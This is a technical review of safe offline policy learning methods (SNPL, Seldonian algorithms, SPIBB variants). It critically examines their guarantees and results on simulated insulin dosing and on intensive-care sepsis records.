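Splitting the data works badly when the differences between policies are small compared with the noise, because a policy that looks safe in one part often looks unsafe in the other. SNPL (safe noisy policy learning), a method from Cho and colleagues, uses the whole data set both to choose candidates and to test them. It limits how much the choice of candidates can depend on any one observation, so a modest correction is enough to keep the bounds valid.

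The problem statement is close to the Seldonian one. There is one *goal* outcome to maximise and a set of *guardrail* outcomes to protect. If *V*ⱼ(π) is the average of outcome *j* under policy π, and π₀ is a baseline policy, the returned policy must satisfy

$$V_j(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ (1+w_j)\,V_j(\pi_0)\quad\text{for every guardrail } j$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The weight *w*ⱼ is zero or negative and sets how much deterioration the user accepts. If a patient has no lows on 90 per cent of days, *w* = 0 requires the new policy to do at least as well, while *w* = −0.05 accepts 85.5 per cent. A single δ covers all the guardrails together, whereas Thomas and colleagues give each constraint its own. The goal can also be a guardrail, which adds a guarantee that the main objective will not get worse.

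The main idea, *ε-stability*, comes from research on privacy. A randomised selection procedure is ε-stable if replacing any one observation changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If ε is small, the selection can reveal little about the particular data set, and bounds computed from the same data are only slightly too optimistic. To correct for this, SNPL computes them at a stricter level:

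$$\delta'=(\delta-\beta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of observations and β is any number between 0 and δ. The algorithm chooses β to make δ′ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues use ε = 0.1/√*n*. With δ = 0.05, that gives δ′ of about 0.040, a much smaller reduction than dividing δ among thousands of policies would require.

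The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a random threshold centred on zero.
2. Go through the policies one at a time. For each, take the lowest of its guardrail bounds and add fresh random noise.
3. If the result exceeds the threshold, add the policy to the finalists, and stop when there are η of them.
4. Compute exact bounds for the finalists at δ′, using the union bound or sup-t to cover all of them. Return the one with the best estimated goal outcome among those that pass, or the baseline if none does.

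The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero. Its scale is 4*B*η/ε in the second step and half that for the threshold, where *B* is the most one observation can change a bound.

#### Results on text messages

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on non-medical data from a randomised trial at a large consumer technology company. The trial compared two treatments that affected the cost of sending text messages and how many users stayed with the service. The researchers used most of the 1.2 million observations to construct 2,949 candidate policies, leaving about 13,000 observations for choosing a policy and testing it. The returned policy had to keep at least as many users as the baseline without raising costs by more than 50 per cent. They set the error limit δ to 0.1 and ran 300 simulations at each sample size, drawing from the 13,000 observations with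 replacement.

With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 per cent of simulations. The alternatives were three data splits and a union bound over all 2,949 policies, and the best of them returned one in 34 per cent. SNPL's average gain in the goal outcome was also 150 per cent larger, and it never returned a policy that violated a guardrail. With approximate bounds, SNPL's advantage was smaller, and at 4,000 observations the union bound achieved the larger gain.

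The noisy search may have contributed little to this success. With the paper's settings, *B* is at least 8/*n* and η is 10, so at 12,000 observations the noise has a scale of about 29, while the differences between policies lie between −1 and 1. Noise that large would make the choice of the ten finalists almost random, and SNPL's advantage would then come from correcting for ten policies instead of 2,949. An almost random short list works well only if many of the candidates are safe.

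A synthetic test by Cho and colleagues fits this explanation. They constructed data with clearer differences between policies to show that their method, SNPL, is meant for noisier problems. With 2,500 candidates, SNPL returned a new policy in 20 per cent of simulations, compared with 54 per cent for the union bound and 51 per cent for a split that used a quarter of the data to choose a candidate.

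One patient's diary has far too few observations to make the noise small. With 180 observations, two equally likely treatments, a single finalist and the largest ε that Cho and colleagues recommend, the noise would still have a scale of about 4.8. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of records might benefit, but a deliberate short list seems better for bolus calculators.

The text-message experiment also shows a weakness of data splitting with approximate bounds. When the algorithm used three quarters of a small sample to choose a candidate, up to 44 per cent of the policies it returned violated a guardrail. That percentage excludes runs that kept the baseline, so it does not by itself contradict the 10 per cent limit. But a few dozen or even a hundred test observations may be too few for the normal approximation to be accurate.

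### How the Seldonian Toolkit searches

In the Seldonian Toolkit, the user types the safety constraint as a line of text. The insulin example uses `J_pi_new_US_[1] >= -5.4`. J is an expected return, pi_new is the new policy, US stands for importance sampling with unequal support, and [1] selects the first auxiliary return. Without the [1], the constraint would apply to the primary return. The limit of −5.4 is the auxiliary return of the existing treatment, which the developers obtained by simulating 5,000 days. Collecting that many days from one real patient would take almost 14 years, so a clinic would have to estimate the limit from far fewer days or use the comparative form of the constraint.

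Candidate selection has to find the best range of CR and CF that is likely to pass. The Toolkit's usual optimiser follows gradients, changing the parameters in small steps in the direction that improves the result. This method doesn't work for ranges. If the edge of a range moves slightly, the same logged days usually remain inside, so the estimate doesn't change and the gradient is zero. When the edge crosses a logged day, the estimate jumps and the gradient is undefined. For example, if 45 days average −0.10 and a day at −0.55 drops out, the average jumps to −0.09.

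The developers therefore used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only the score of each trial solution. It draws a batch of solutions from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones, and repeats. They added a *barrier function*, which gives a poor score to any solution that is likely to fail the safety test. In the regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, this score gets worse as the predicted violation grows, so a search that starts among unsafe solutions can still move towards safer ones.

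#### Why free-sized ranges shrank

The number of comparisons also explains why the Toolkit's free-sized ranges shrank around a few good days. With 90 days for choosing a candidate, rectangles of any size and shape can pick out up to about 17 million groups of days. Some of those groups will, by chance, contain only a few excellent days.

The safety test still protects the patient from such a candidate, but it will usually return No Solution Found (NSF), and the search will be wasted. This is because only a few test days will fall inside a tiny range. With five days and a standard deviation of 0.1, the Student's *t* margin is about 0.095, nearly four times the margin for 45 days.

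The developers required the new range to be a square with a third of the original area, so the search chose only its centre. This reduces the number of possible groups to at most about 33,000. More importantly, each candidate contains about 30 of the 90 days in each half of the diary, so a few lucky days cannot determine its score. However, the algorithm cannot find a long, thin range, even if the patient is sensitive to only one of the two parameters.

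The tutorial's printed formula for the centre contains a mistake. The doctor's range for CR is 5 to 15 and the square is 5.77 wide, so the centre should be able to move by 4.23. The formula lets it move by 5.77, so a square could reach a CR of about 16.5. The diary has no days with a CR above 15, so the estimate for such a square would not cover all the settings the patient might use.

### What to do after No Solution Found

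The simplest response to NSF is to keep the existing treatment. Chittepu and colleagues leave the decision to the practitioner, who may similarly go back to the original model. Thomas and colleagues reject switching to a conventional algorithm, arguing that a lack of data does not justify giving up guarantees.

A clinic can also collect more data. It can then use the whole first diary, including the days used in the failed test, to choose a new candidate, and test that candidate only on the new days, which had no influence on the choice. The clinic can also use the first diary to cut a list of 27 ranges to the one or two most promising, so the next test can use a narrower margin.

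Each new test adds to the total risk of a violation. If a clinic runs a test for a patient every three months at δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one violation over the year could be almost 20 per cent. To keep the yearly total at 5 per cent, each test should use δ = 0.0125, which raises the margin for one candidate with 45 days from 0.025 to about 0.035.

Collecting enough data may not be realistic. If the best range improves the auxiliary return by only 0.02, a test of 27 candidates would need roughly seven years of records to have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. More data also cannot help if the constraints contradict each other. In an example from Thomas and colleagues about job applications, a user wants both the average prediction and the average prediction error to be similar for two groups. No solution can satisfy both constraints, so the algorithm should return NSF however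 much data it has.

The clinic may then decide to relax the constraint by accepting a small increase in mild lows, replacing the comparison with a fixed limit, or raising δ. It has to decide before it sees the data for the next test. If it tries δ = 0.05, then 0.10 and then 0.20 on the same diary until the candidate passes, the real limit is 0.20, whatever δ the final report gives. Raising the permitted number of lows until the candidate passes is a similar mistake, because the clinic is then using the data to choose the constraint as well as the policy.

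## Tests on simulated insulin patients

With a simulator, researchers can run a Seldonian algorithm on many diaries from one patient and count the unsafe policies it returns. Thomas and colleagues did this for their insulin algorithm, and the developers of the Seldonian Toolkit later built a similar test in a different simulator.

### Two hundred diaries from one virtual adult

Thomas and colleagues ran their main experiment on adult#003, a simulated patient in T1DMS who eats three meals a day of random size at random times and takes a constant basal dose. The doctor's range, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, includes some of the best settings for this patient (CR near 10) and some that cause frequent low blood sugar (CR near 8.5). They tested diary lengths from five days to a year. At each length they ran 200 trials with δ = 0.05 and the 27 candidate ranges described earlier, then estimated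 the expected return of each resulting treatment from 500 further simulated days.

The primary return is the two-sided score given at the start. The auxiliary return keeps only the penalty for readings below 108 mg/dL:

$$r'(H)=-\frac{1}{1441}\sum_{t=0}^{1440}\frac{\max(0,\,108-g_t)^2}{1623}$$

This measure penalises some healthy readings, such as 90 mg/dL, so it is not quite a measure of hypoglycaemia. Nine hours at 90 count as much as one hour at 54. A new policy could therefore add an hour of hypoglycaemia at 54, remove nine hours at 90, and still satisfy the constraint. Thomas and colleagues called the measure the prevalence of hypoglycaemia in the preprint, but changed this to the more accurate "prevalence of low blood sugar" in the published paper.

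For comparison, they ran the same search without the constraint. This version estimates the primary return of all 27 ranges from the same diary and returns the highest. The two accounts of the experiment give these results:

| | Preprint, 2017 | Published paper, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment's expected primary return | −0.115 | −0.1116 |
| Seldonian algorithm first returns new policies | about 30 days | about 30 days |
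| It returns them frequently | 100–150 days | about 75 days |
| Result at about 180 days | a new policy in almost every trial | a new policy in every trial |
| Unsafe policies from the Seldonian algorithm | none | none |
| Unconstrained search is unsafe in under 5% of trials | from about 75 days | from about 75 days |

The preprint summarizes the data needed as three to six months, and the paper as one to five. Much of this difference comes from how the results are described. Both versions report the first new policies after a month, and the paper's supplement equates "5 months" with roughly 180 days, which is closer to six months. However, frequent solutions do start earlier in the paper, at 75 days instead of 100 to 150, and neither version explains why. The scoring rule doesn't account for the change, because the two versions of it differ only in rounding once the preprint's mmol/L values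 are converted.

### How much the absence of violations proves

If an algorithm never violates its constraint in 200 independent trials, its true violation rate is below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, well under the 5 per cent limit. A rate this low is expected from a cautious design that divides δ among 28 bounds and adds the margins for the old and new treatments.

The evidence is weaker for the policies that a patient would receive. Suppose the algorithm returns a new policy for 40 of 200 short diaries, and all 40 are safe. The share of unsafe policies among those it returns could still be as high as 7 per cent.

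This experiment also used a control variate, the deliberately wrong patient model described earlier, to improve the estimates. Without it, Thomas and colleagues did see some violations, though at a rate well below 5 per cent.

### Why the unconstrained search went wrong

The unconstrained search often returned ranges that increased low glucose, although its objective penalised lows twice as heavily as highs. A detail in the results suggests that the objective was not badly chosen. Every policy from the Seldonian algorithm had an expected primary return of at least −0.1116, the starting value, and Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that none was unsafe. This inference is valid only if every candidate range that increases lows also reduces the primary return.

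For this patient, the same ranges did poorly on both scores. The unconstrained search chose unsafe ranges because it had too little data to distinguish them from safe ones, and with more data it mostly stopped. An approach that guards only against a fall in the primary return, such as the 2015 method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, would have needed to exclude the same ranges. So the main experiment tests the confidence bounds well, but not the benefit of keeping safety separate from the main objective.

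The Seldonian algorithm's advantage was narrow. By the time it was returning new policies frequently, the unconstrained search was already safe in at least 95 per cent of trials. A clinic that waited 75 days and then ran the unconstrained search would have done about as well with this patient. But the clinic could not have known that 75 days was enough, since another patient might need 30 days or 300. The researchers know it only because they could run the search 200 times and check every policy it returned.

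Neither algorithm could choose settings outside the doctor's range. Thomas and colleagues argue that this limit was not what protected the simulated patients, because the unconstrained search had the same limit and still increased low blood sugar. Their argument is convincing for the range they used, but a doctor who chose a range with no dangerous settings would need the algorithm less.

### A patient who was already well controlled

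Under the starting treatment, adult#003 spends 1.02 per cent of the day at or below 70 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes. The printed figure for time at or above 180 mg/dL is 0.0583 per cent, less than a minute. That leaves almost 99 per cent of the day between the two limits. (If the researchers printed a fraction as a percentage, the share would be 93 per cent, which is still high.)

There was therefore little to gain, because the best settings in the range have an expected primary return of roughly −0.10, compared with −0.1116 at the start. This is similar to the difference between a steady blood glucose of 127 mg/dL all day, which would score about −0.11, and a steady 126 mg/dL, which would score about −0.10.

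Because the treatments were nearly alike, distinguishing between them is a more impressive statistical result but a less impressive medical one. At every diary length, the Seldonian algorithm either reduced the time below 70 or left the treatment unchanged. It often increased the time above 180 and slightly raised the average glucose level, which it had not been set up to avoid.

### Other definitions of harm

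Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials for each instead of 200. Zero violations in 32 trials would show only that the true violation rate is below about 9 per cent. Showing that the rate is under 5 per cent would take 59 trials without a violation.

One constraint limited the fraction of the day that blood glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL. This is closer to what a doctor means by hypoglycaemia, but the algorithm needed more data before it returned new policies. The researchers think this is probably because most readings are above 70 and contribute nothing to the score, whereas the original auxiliary return uses every reading below 108. Another constraint used the primary return as the auxiliary return, so a new policy had to improve the overall score. The unconstrained search sometimes reduced that score, while the Seldonian algorithm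 stayed within its limit.

#### When the objective and the constraint conflict

The most interesting of the three limited the time at or above 180 mg/dL. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 ranges and found that each one either increased this time or reduced the primary return. The Seldonian algorithm returned NSF in every trial. The unconstrained search continued to increase high glucose even with a year of data, because its objective favoured high glucose and more data only made it better at optimising that objective.

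The researchers call the Seldonian algorithm's response ideal, but the algorithm's published steps do not fully explain that response. The algorithm returns the best candidate that passes the safety test, without checking that it improves on the starting treatment. If some range reduced high glucose but was worse than the starting treatment on the main measure, the primary return, then under those steps the algorithm should have returned it once the diary contained enough evidence.

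The NSFs are more likely to have come from a lack of evidence than from the algorithm having detected the conflict. The vertical scale of the published chart covers differences of only 3 or 4 per cent in the time above 180. Even with a year of data, the two bounds could confirm a difference that small only if the patient's time above 180 varied from day to day by less than a tenth of its average. The researchers' program may also include a check that the published steps omit.

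The conflict was also clinically tiny. Even if the printed percentages are really fractions, the chart's full scale covers about three minutes a day. The example shows that a constraint can block an objective that conflicts with it, but it provides little evidence of how the algorithm would handle a conflict with serious consequences on both sides.

#### A worse starting range and nine more adults

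In another test, the doctor's range for adult#003 was 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF. These settings give too little insulin for the meal and a very large correction. At 180 mg/dL, a CF of 5 adds 14.4 units, compared with 6 units at a CF of 12. The starting treatment caused both highs and lows, so a better range could reduce both. The Seldonian algorithm found such ranges after a short diary and never returned an unsafe one in 32 trials. Its tendency to exchange lows for highs in the main experiment therefore came from the good starting range, which left little else to improve.

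Thomas and colleagues then ran all four constraints on each of the ten adults in their version of T1DMS, with 32 trials per combination. They kept the range chosen for adult#003, although it suited some of the others badly. They report a violation rate well below 5 per cent in every case, which means none or perhaps one violation at each diary length, since one in 32 trials is 3 per cent. The unconstrained search frequently returned unsafe policies.

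For eight of the ten adults, the constraint on high glucose conflicted with the primary return, and the algorithm usually returned NSF. (The footnote reporting this refers to time spent hypoglycaemic, but the experiment limited high glucose.) The researchers warn against reading much into these patients' absolute glucose figures because they depend mainly on how well the borrowed range happened to fit.

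Testing on ten simulated adults makes it much less likely that the main result was peculiar to one virtual patient. However, all ten are simulated with the same equations and differ only in their parameters. The test did not include children, so it provides no evidence about them.

### The Seldonian Toolkit's patient

The Seldonian Toolkit example uses the simulated patient adult#008 from simglucose. Each of the day's three main meals occurs with probability 0.95, and a snack follows with probability 0.3. The controller gives only boluses, whereas Thomas and colleagues also kept a constant basal dose.

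The score for a glucose reading *g* is

$$r_0(g)=\begin{cases}-1.5\times10^{-8}\,|g-108|^5 & \text{if } g<108\\[2pt] -1.6\times10^{-4}\,(g-108)^2 & \text{if } g\ge108\end{cases}$$

and the day's primary return is the average over 480 readings. The auxiliary return replaces the second line with zero. The reported results confirm that the fifth power, which the printed formula lacks, belongs there. Without it, the worst possible reading would score about −0.000001, and no average could reach −5.4, the starting treatment's expected auxiliary return.

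#### A very poor starting treatment

The simulation stops if glucose falls below 36 mg/dL or rises above 350 mg/dL, and every remaining reading that day receives the score for 36 mg/dL, about −29. An average score of −5.4 is therefore equivalent to about four and a half hours a day at 36 mg/dL, roughly half the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia. In the other experiment, Adult#003 initially spent 15 minutes a day at or below 70 mg/dL.

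Because the constraint only compares a new policy with this starting treatment, a policy could pass and still be intolerable for a real person.

The auxiliary return is meant to penalise only low glucose, but the stopping rule also makes it penalise severe highs. A day that ends because glucose exceeds 350 receives the same −29 for its remaining readings, so the safety score counts a severe high as a severe low.

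#### Results and diary length

The Seldonian Toolkit developers ran 100 trials at each of ten dataset sizes, from about 3 to 2,500 days, and checked each policy on 2,000 simulated days. With δ = 0.05, the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies at about 15 days of data, returned one in every trial at about 1,000 days, and never returned an unsafe policy. The same search without the constraint or the safety test still produced some unsafe policies with 100 days of data. Both algorithms reached about the same primary return, and the Seldonian algorithm beat the starting value of −6.1 with fewer than 50 days of data.

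The diary lengths are approximate because each length tested was a little over twice the one before. The two nearest to 1,000 days were about 540 and 1,160. A patient might need to keep a diary for three years before a new policy was certain.

The early solutions are a more serious concern because, in a 15-day diary, only two or three of the days kept for the safety test fall inside a candidate square. A square that caused immediate, severe lows on one day in five and no lows otherwise would have an expected auxiliary return of about −5.8, which violates the constraint. But there would be a 51 per cent chance that three test days contained no lows.

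The test would need at least 15 perfect days inside the square, or about 90 days of diary records, to give a guarantee that holds for any distribution of returns. Any policy that the algorithm produces sooner depends on an assumption about that distribution. None of those early policies was unsafe, but there were few of them, and 100 trials without a violation only limit the true violation rate to below about 3 per cent.

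Treating the estimated limit of −5.4 as exact hardly matters in this experiment, because with returns between −29 and 0, an average over 5,000 days has a standard error of at most 0.16. With 90 days of data from a real patient, the standard error could be as large as 1.2.

#### Two scores that nearly coincide

Low glucose and early stops account for 5.4 of the 6.1 points that the starting treatment loses, so an algorithm that improves the primary return will usually also improve the auxiliary return. The Seldonian Toolkit developers acknowledge that the two scores are well aligned and say it is unsurprising that the constraint does not reduce performance. As with adult#003, the constraint mainly protects against chance errors in short diaries.

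The developers also state that the approach works for the other patients in simglucose, but they give no results for them. The claim is hard to reconcile with their own warning that many patients' glucose reaches impossible levels. The simglucose evidence covers one patient, selected as suitable, compared with ten in T1DMS.

### Insulin learners without a Seldonian guarantee

Other researchers have tried to make learning from logged data safer without setting a limit on the probability of harm. Emerson, Guy and McConville studied hybrid closed-loop systems in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (2023). In these systems, a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the basal dose from an insulin pump throughout the day, while the patient still takes boluses for meals. Its inputs are the last four hours of glucose readings and estimates of how much earlier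 insulin and carbohydrate is still active.

The three algorithms tested learn to predict the total future reward of each possible dose. These predictions can be far too high for doses that rarely appear in the data, and an algorithm that picks the dose with the highest prediction will tend to pick the overestimated ones. Batch constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only doses similar to the logged ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its predictions for doses that are rare in the data. TD3-BC adds a reward for imitating the logged treatment.

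Emerson and colleagues tested offline learning on 30 virtual patients, ten each of children, adolescents and adults. It kept glucose in the healthy range for 65.3 per cent of the day, compared with 61.6 per cent for the strongest existing method they tested. The gain is about 53 minutes a day, and low-glucose events did not increase. The algorithms used less than a tenth of the data that trial-and-error learning needs for stable performance. This reduction is useful because earlier trial-and-error methods they cite took 1,530 and 7,000 simulated days to learn a personal dosing policy.

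These improvements are larger than adult#003 could have shown, and they cover a wider range of patients and more realistic treatment. The researchers also tested wrong bolus doses, irregular meals and false low readings caused by pressure on the sensor. But they established the finding about low glucose by running the finished policies in the simulator, which is a different sort of evidence from a Seldonian guarantee. These algorithms have no step that would delay a new policy for a real patient until that patient's data showed it to be safe.

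If the logged treatment sometimes causes low blood sugar, a policy that stays close to the logged doses can cause it more often. Thomas and colleagues contrast their guarantee for one person with the usual way of testing bolus calculators, in which researchers show a significant improvement across a whole population.

#### A reward that favours ending the simulation

The score that Emerson and colleagues use illustrates again how hard it is to put safety into a reward. They take the negative of the Magni risk function, an established measure of the clinical danger of a glucose level:

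$$\text{risk}(g)=10\,\big(3.5506\,(\ln(g)^{0.8353}-3.7932)\big)^2$$

By this measure, a reading of 54 mg/dL is as bad as one of about 368. Under the two scores discussed earlier, it is as bad as readings of 184 and 315.

Every reward is zero or negative, so an algorithm can avoid further losses by driving glucose to a level that ends the simulation and would kill a real patient. Designers must anticipate this problem to prevent it. Emerson and colleagues subtract 100,000 points when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL, and the Toolkit fills the rest of the day with the worst score.

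#### Combining the two approaches

In principle, an offline learner could propose a policy and a Seldonian safety test could accept or reject it, but the number of decisions makes this difficult. A controller that sets the basal dose every three minutes makes 480 choices a day. If the new policy were only 1 per cent more likely than the old one to make each logged choice, the importance weight for that day would be 1.01⁴⁸⁰, or about 119.

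Emerson and colleagues chose a simulator partly to avoid relying on what they call unverified offline evaluation methods. The Seldonian experiments rely entirely on such methods, which is practical only because the experiments draw CR and CF at random once a day.

### Evidence from patients

Both Seldonian insulin experiments used only simulators, and neither group presents its algorithm as ready for use. The Seldonian Toolkit developers tell readers not to change their own treatment based on the tutorial, and say real use would need a medical research team and ethical approval.

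Most clinical evidence for automated insulin dosing comes from conventional control methods. Emerson and colleagues cite trials in adults and children in which hybrid closed-loop systems were associated with more time in the recommended glucose range. Most commercial systems either react to the gap between the current glucose level and its target or use a simplified model to predict future glucose levels. Thomas and colleagues describe *run-to-run* control, which has had promising results in patients. It divides the day into segments and adjusts each segment's dose according to how well the previous day's dose worked.

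Reinforcement learning has had less clinical success, which Emerson and colleagues attribute partly to its lack of meaningful safety guarantees. They mention algorithms trained on patient data by Javad and colleagues, for the daily basal dose, and by Shi and colleagues, for hourly doses, but consider both too slow to handle the changes that follow meals and exercise. Learning from patients' records is also a much weaker test than treating patients with the resulting algorithm.

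Thomas and colleagues suggest using their method alongside established ones. A run-to-run controller's gain sets how strongly it reacts to the previous day's error, and clinicians have to estimate the gain for the population or tune it for each person. A Seldonian algorithm could adjust the gain using the patient's own data, leaving it unchanged until there was strong enough evidence for a better value. The algorithm's role would be modest, but it would start from a treatment that already works in people.

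Thomas and colleagues would want a better bolus formula before any clinical use. Theirs ignores *insulin on board*, the insulin from earlier injections that is still active. If a patient takes a correction dose and checks again an hour later, the formula can prescribe a second correction for glucose that the first dose is already bringing down. They also suggest including physical activity, adjusting the basal dose together with the bolus, and modelling the delay before an injection affects the readings. They recommend new simulations with these features and the exact constraint the clinic intends to use. The 180-day figure for adult#003 may not hold after those changes, because a more flexible policy has more settings to compare and the amount of data needed depends on how much the patient's days vary.

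## Repeated dosing decisions in intensive care

The insulin experiments could treat each day as a single decision, but intensive care does not allow this because each dose changes the patient's condition before clinicians choose the next. A patient with sepsis receives intravenous fluids and often vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and clinicians revise both every few hours.

Clinicians in intensive care dose patients repeatedly, so the importance weights for successive doses multiply. Few records cover each combination of patient condition and dose. No simulator gives the true outcome of an untried treatment, so researchers cannot check a new policy on virtual patients.

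### Patients as states, doses as actions

Most of this work follows a 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues, which turned hospital records into a Markov decision process with a limited number of states and actions. The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), Satija, Pineau and colleagues use the same construction for 20,954 patients with sepsis, of whom 2,888 died. They divide each stay into four-hour steps, describe the patient at each step by 48 variables such as age, heart rate and blood tests, and group these descriptions into 750 clusters, which are the states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

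That makes 18,750 combinations of state and action. In an average state, the clinicians' most common treatment appears about 138 times in the training data and accounts for about half of that state's observations. The other 24 treatments average roughly five observations each.

An algorithm that relies on averages from such small samples will tend to pick treatments that happened to go well, as in the search over insulin settings. Satija and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that the 2018 model recommended implausibly aggressive treatment. In Satija and colleagues' own experiment, a conventional learner that maximised survival alone chose treatments that clinicians had given an average of only 5.3 times to patients in the same state.

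### Staying with the clinicians where data are scarce

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published in 2019, limits where the policy can change. It counts how often each treatment appears in each state in the logged data. If the count is above a threshold, the algorithm can change how often the policy gives that treatment in that state. Otherwise the new policy gives it as often as the clinicians did.

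A later version, Soft-SPIBB, replaces the threshold with a budget. Each treatment has an error *e*(*x*, *a*) that shrinks with more observations, so changing the probability of a rarely observed treatment uses more of the budget. Suppose that in one state clinicians gave no vasopressor 400 times, a low dose 100 times and a high dose 4 times. If the error is one over the square root of the count, the three errors are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.03, the algorithm can shift 20 percentage points of probability from no vasopressor to the low dose, or only about 5 points to the high dose.

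Both versions have a single objective. Satija and colleagues, a group that includes Thomas, extend the soft version to several. Their first variant, S-OPT, works as follows:

1. Estimate a model of the patients from the records, using the observed frequencies of moving from one state to another after each treatment.
2. For each objective *k*, use the model to predict the return *q̂*ₖ(*x*, *a*) after treatment *a* in state *x*. Subtract the average return under the clinicians' policy in that state to get the *advantage* *Â*ₖ(*x*, *a*).
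3. In each state, choose the treatment probabilities π(*a*|*x*) that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_k \lambda_k\,\hat q_k(x,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\hat A_k(x,a)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here π_b is the behaviour policy and ε is the budget. The last condition requires the new mix of treatments to do at least as well as the clinicians' mix on every objective. If this holds in every state, the new policy's expected returns in the model are no lower than the clinicians'. The behaviour policy always satisfies both conditions, so S-OPT returns the existing treatment when it finds nothing better and never needs a separate NSF output.

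The weights λ determine what the algorithm maximises. With λ = (1, 0), it maximises the first return and uses the second only as a constraint, as with the primary and auxiliary returns in the insulin problem. With λ = (1, 1), it maximises their sum. A badly chosen λ may lead to a disappointing policy, but a gain on one objective still cannot make up for a loss on another, because the advantage condition applies to each objective separately.

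The second variant, H-OPT, is closer to the insulin algorithm. It learns a policy from one part of the data, mixes it with the behaviour policy in ten proportions, and tests the mixtures on the other part using importance sampling and Student's *t*-test. A mixture passes if its lower bound on each return, computed at δ divided by the number of objectives, is at least the clinicians' observed average. H-OPT returns the best mixture that passes, or the behaviour policy if none does. The division corrects for testing several objectives, but not for testing ten mixtures on the same data. The extra risk is not included in δ, though it is probably small because the mixtures are similar. The test also treats the clinicians' average as exact.

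### The guarantee for S-OPT

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy from S-OPT satisfies

$$v_k^{\pi}(x)-v_k^{\pi_b}(x)\ \ge\ -\frac{\epsilon\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

for every state and objective. Here *v* is the true expected return from state *x*, *v*ₘₐₓ is its largest possible value, and γ is the discount factor, which makes a later reward count for slightly less. The theorem limits how much worse the new policy can be, and does not rule out some loss.

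The method assumes that the cluster and the dose are enough to predict what happens next, so that a patient's earlier history adds nothing. It also assumes that all the data come from a single known behaviour policy, although intensive-care records contain the decisions of many clinicians. Satija and colleagues note that later work allows that policy to be estimated, but they leave data from several unknown policies to future research.

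For sepsis, the guarantee is very weak. The survival return runs from −100 to 100 and γ is 0.99, so even a small ε of 0.01 permits a loss of 0.01 × 100/0.01 = 100 points, half the scale. The error *e* limits the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities of the next state, which can never be more than 2. With 750 states, the formula in the proof gives a limit of about 2.8 for a treatment with 138 observations, so it provides no information about even the clinicians' most common choice in an average state.

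Satija and colleagues did not rely on the guarantee in their sepsis experiment. Following the Soft-SPIBB paper, they fixed δ at 1 for S-OPT and adjusted only ε. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so setting δ to 1 reduces that lower bound to zero. S-OPT is still a cautious learning method in this experiment, but the evidence for its safety has to come from its results.

### A test with known answers

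Satija and colleagues first tested both variants on an artificial problem in which an agent crosses a grid of 100 squares, about 30 per cent of which are pits. One return rewards reaching the far corner quickly, and the other penalises time in the pits. The behaviour policies mixed the best policy with random movement, and the data sets contained 10 to 2,000 episodes. The researchers generated 100 grids and calculated the true returns of every policy.

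With δ = 0.1, each variant did worse than the behaviour policy on either return in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, whatever the amount of data. Maximising the weighted sum without constraints failed often, even with 2,000 episodes. Adding the advantage condition without the limit on poorly documented actions failed often with little data and less often with more. This supports SPIBB's central idea, since a model's advantage estimates are unreliable without enough observations.

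S-OPT improved on the behaviour policy more than H-OPT did from the same data, provided that the researchers tuned ε. They tuned it on one grid by discarding values that broke the constraints there. They could check this because they knew the true returns, which a hospital would not. When the researchers added more types of pit, each with its own return, both variants handled up to 17 objectives, but beyond that they mostly defaulted to the behaviour policy.

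### Results from the intensive-care records

For sepsis, the first return is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise. The second return subtracts 10 points whenever the policy gives a *rare treatment*, one that appears fewer than ten times in that state in the training data. Satija and colleagues report the second return with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The clinicians score 13.6, which corresponds to at least 1.4 rare treatments per stay, so rare treatments by this definition are part of ordinary care.

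The researchers randomly split the patients ten times, using 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for the final estimates. They used two off-policy estimation methods, doubly robust and weighted doubly robust. Each cell below gives the doubly robust estimates of the survival return and the rare-treatment return. The clinicians scored 64.8 on the survival return and 13.6 on the rare-treatment return.

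| Method | λ = (1, 0) | λ = (1, 1) | λ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 97.7 / 27.6 | 87.2 / 2.4 | 58.3 / 0.04 |
| Advantage condition only | 91.6 / 15.2 | 86.8 / 2.5 | 76.1 / 0.07 |
| S-OPT | 66.1 / 13.4 | 86.8 / 2.5 | 76.1 / 0.07 |
| H-OPT | 66.0 / 13.4 | 86.4 / 2.6 | 76.5 / 0.09 |

The constraints matter most in the first column, where the algorithm optimizes only for survival. The unconstrained learner doubles the rare-treatment return, while S-OPT and H-OPT keep it just below the clinicians' level and gain little. Satija and colleagues elsewhere report the same figure as H-OPT's, 66.0, for the clinicians on a test set, so H-OPT probably returned the existing treatment policy.

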